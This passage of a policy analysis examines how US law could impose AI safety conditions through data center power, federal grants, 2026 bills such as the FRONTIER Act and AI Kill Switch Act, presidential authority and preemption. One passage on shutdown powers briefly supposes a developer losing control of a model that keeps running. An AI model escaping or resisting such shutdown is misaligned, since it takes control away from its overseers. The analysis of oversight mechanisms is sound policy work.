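An AI safety law with a similar backstop should therefore define a state's failure to include refusal, delay, approval with impossible conditions, and adoption of a program that the state doesn't carry out. It should also set a deadline for the federal agency to act and say whether a data center may operate in the meantime.

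### Grants with conditions

Congress can also pay states to cooperate. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. A funding condition must serve the general welfare, be clear before the state accepts the money, relate to the purpose of the spending and not require the state to violate the Constitution. The offer must not be so large that the state has no real choice.

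In *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the Supreme Court found an offer of federal money coercive. Congress had told states to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money, which could be more than 10 percent of a state's budget. In *Dole*, South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget. For a state that spends $60 billion a year, those shares would be $6 billion and $300 million. A new grant near the lower figure would probably not be coercive, particularly if states that refused it kept all their other federal money.

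The requirement of a related purpose affects the three conditions differently. Congress could easily tie money for grid upgrades to condition C, the power cutoff, because the grid needs to be able to shed large loads. Tying the same money to testing AI models would be harder. A grant for state AI offices would fit condition B better and could pay for the staff they would need.

Grants are unlikely to be enough on their own. The states with the most planned data centers matter most for AI, and they may expect those projects to bring in far more investment and tax revenue than Congress would offer. The president also cannot add a grant condition that Congress left out, an objection states could raise to Trump's 2025 order on broadband money.

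### Data center bills in 2026

Members of Congress introduced many other data center bills in 2026. E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress* describes the DATA Act and the Power for the People Act, and its *Trump AI directive could spur congressional action on data centers* describes the No Harm Data Centers Act. Davidson's (2026) *Bipartisan bill would force data centers to find own power sources* describes the GRID Act.

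| Bill | What it would do | How it uses federal power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Harm Data Centers Act (H.R. 8033) | Give FERC new powers to help set rates, and require environmental studies | Expands FERC's authority | Introduced in the House |
| Senator Martin Heinrich's bill | Make large customers finance the grid infrastructure they need | Places a duty on the customer | Introduced in the Senate in summer 2026 |
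| Power for the People Act (S. 3682) | Keep data centers' costs off the bills of households and small businesses | Sets rules on who pays | Introduced in the Senate |
| GRID Act | Make data centers get their power from sources separate from the grid | Places a duty on the company | Introduced in the Senate in February |
| DATA Act (S. 3585) | Loosen regulation for companies that build isolated power systems | Removes federal rules | Introduced in the Senate |
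| S. 4214 | Stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards | Bans the activity directly | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on March 25 |

All but the last are mainly about the supply and cost of electricity. The GRID Act and the DATA Act could make a safety condition harder to enforce, because they would move data centers away from the utilities that could check a certificate or disconnect the power. A company using the DATA Act's exemption would have to give up any connection to the grid, as JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* explains, so the exemption may not suit every company.

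Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), most closely links data centers to AI safety. Its official title calls for a moratorium until Congress enacts a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored it in the House. The bill would probably be constitutional, but it would stop even companies with excellent security from building, while letting careless ones keep using the data centers they already had. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, later called for a national moratorium too, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*.

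This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

### Regulating AI developers directly

Congress could regulate AI directly, without relying on its authority over electricity, by licensing developers or requiring tests of their models. It already requires a federal license to run a nuclear reactor, wherever the reactor is and whoever buys the power.

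The most detailed proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and others introduced in July. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size, starting with any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill covers much of the same ground as the sample conditions:

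- **Security.** Large developers would have to publish a plan that covers the protection of model weights, follow it and pay for an independent audit each year. Like California's law, this is less specific than condition A, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the plans.
- **Testing.** The largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed organization to assess continuously whether they were controlling catastrophic risks. This tier covers companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. The assessment is close to condition B, although the company would not have to wait for approval before every training run or release.
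- **Shutdown.** The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

The last of these powers has an advantage over condition C because an order to the developer applies to the model wherever it runs, while cutting the power stops one campus and everyone who uses it. But if the developer has lost control of the model or refuses to turn it off, someone may still need to disconnect the site. Congress could combine the two by letting the secretary enforce an order through the utility and the owner of the backup generators.

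The July summary does not mention such a link, and one provision might prevent one. That provision makes the bill's emergency orders the only way any federal official may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The energy secretary probably could not then use the Federal Power Act's emergency powers to shut down a campus for that reason. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

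Two other House members proposed a narrower law, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the most advanced developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Homeland Security Department could order them to use it, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Their draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). But the talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*,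 2026). A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

For condition B, direct regulation is clearly better than an electricity condition. It applies to the company that trains the model, even if the company rents its computers, and it assigns the regulatory work to people who understand AI. For condition A, the choice is closer because a security standard applies to buildings, and a utility knows where the largest ones are.

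### What a president can do alone

A president who cannot get a bill through Congress still needs an existing statute that authorizes the action. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorized it.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the broadest candidate. It lets the president allocate scarce materials, collect information about industry, and require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. The act defines national defense to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. In January 2001, the federal government used it, along with another law, to make gas suppliers keep selling to a nearly bankrupt California utility.

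In October 2023, President Biden used the act's information powers to order companies to report on any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in any safety tests. The order did not require them to run tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A president might go further and use the allocation power to favor companies that accept a safety condition. For example, the government could give campuses that meet condition A priority for large transformers, which are hard to get. A supporter would argue that stolen model weights could strengthen a foreign military. An opponent would answer that the act is for getting the country the goods it needs, not for regulating how companies use them. The act also allows control of the civilian market only for materials that the president finds scarce and essential to national defense.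 After *Learning Resources*, the 2026 decision on import tariffs, courts may be wary of finding a large new power in an old emergency law. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it, so it is a poor basis for a permanent duty.

Government purchasing is legally safer but narrower. Agencies already require cloud companies to meet security standards before handling federal data, and they could require testing of any model they buy. A president would have more trouble using contracts to control the rest of a company's business. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the main purchasing statute probably did not let Biden require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19.

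Finally, a president can ask for promises, as Trump did with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The first seven companies to sign agreed to secure their own power and pay for all the equipment that delivers it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). By September, more than 300 organizations had signed, including utilities and cooperatives.

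A pledge is quick, needs no statute and can cover companies in every state. A safety version could include all three conditions. But energy market experts doubted that the electricity pledge would protect households (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026, *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge*), and the White House soon asked Congress to write the pledge into law (E&E News, *Republicans split on how to legislate on data centers*). A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure, an incentive that may be weaker under the next president.

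### National rules or state rules?

The case for a national rule is strongest for testing. A company can train a model in Texas, run it in Ohio and sell it in every state, so a single good evaluation should be enough. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform standards for audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Under a national rule, states would also no longer be tempted to attract data centers with weaker requirements. The federal government has classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state evaluator would not see.

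Opponents of the FRONTIER Act mostly object to the powers states would lose. The act would stop states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws and most rules on how people use AI. But a state that made electricity conditional on an approved evaluation, as Texas or Virginia might want to, would face a serious preemption challenge, because the condition would in effect impose a testing duty. A rule that cuts power during grid emergencies should survive such a challenge.

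An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the override.

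States have also acted while Congress debated. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes them as laboratories whose experiments could guide a national law. It also found that their strictest proposals had failed and that the laws they passed largely reflected what companies were already doing. This weakens the claim that a federal law would eliminate strong state protections, but a weak federal law could still prevent states from passing stronger laws later.

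A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wants Congress to set a minimum and let states go further. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Developers would lose some uniformity, because New York could still require a test that the federal government did not. Congress could reduce duplicate testing by making states accept federal results for anything a federal evaluation had already covered.
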